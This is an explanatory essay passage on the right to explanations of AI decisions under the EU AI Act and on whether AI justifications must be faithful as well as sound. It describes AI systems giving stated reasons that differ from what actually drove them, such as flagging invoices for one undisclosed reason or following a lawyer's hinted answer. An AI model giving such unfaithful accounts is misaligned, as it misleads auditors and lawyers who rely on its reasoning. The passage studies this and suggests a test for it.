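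Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, including those that assess creditworthiness, when a decision that relies on them has legal or similarly serious effects. It applies only where EU law does not already give such a right. According to the National Law Review, amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. Article 86 is separate from those duties but depends on the same category of system, so people may not be able to use it before then.

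These rules protect people affected by decisions and do not cover a doctor or lawyer who asks for advice. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 to set out how its models should behave, is broader. Under it, Claude's reasoning before an answer can be exploratory, but it should lead into the final response and reflect what really drives Claude's behaviour. Anthropic trains Claude towards this aim, but customers can't enforce it. The hint tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.1 predate the document, so they don't show whether newer models come closer to the aim.

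### Whether a sound justification is enough

There are two arguments for asking only that a professional justification be sound. Professionals already judge one another's arguments this way, most clearly in mathematics. Tests of faithfulness also take many runs and give uncertain results, whereas a lawyer can read a cited case in ten minutes.

Whether the stated reasons produced the answer matters when readers use a justification for more than the claim it supports, as they often do. Suppose an AI system selects 40 invoices for an auditor to examine "because the amounts are unusually large". The amounts are large, and size is a good reason to look, but the auditor may assume that the system would have flagged any other large invoice. If the system actually chose invoices because they came from new suppliers, the auditor will miss large ones from old suppliers, even though nothing in the 40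 justifications is false.

Some AI researchers also assume that a model's written reasoning shows how the model worked. Barez and colleagues used a language model to help classify 1,000 papers on such reasoning, and found that 14 of 35 medical papers made this assumption.

Unfaithful reasons can mislead the writer of a legal memorandum too. A lawyer who asks an AI system to confirm that a claim is in time has hinted at an answer. If the system follows the hint, it may give a sound argument that the claim is in time and leave out a better argument that it is late. Checking every cited case would not reveal the omission.

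Soundness is therefore the right test of the argument, but faithfulness matters for anything else the reader infers from it, such as that the system considered both sides. For a memorandum, a quick version of the hint test is usually enough. The lawyer can ask the question again in a fresh conversation and suggest that it is too late to bring the claim. If the system argues for that conclusion just as fluently, its first answer depended more on how the question was worded than on the law, and the lawyer now has both arguments to compare.
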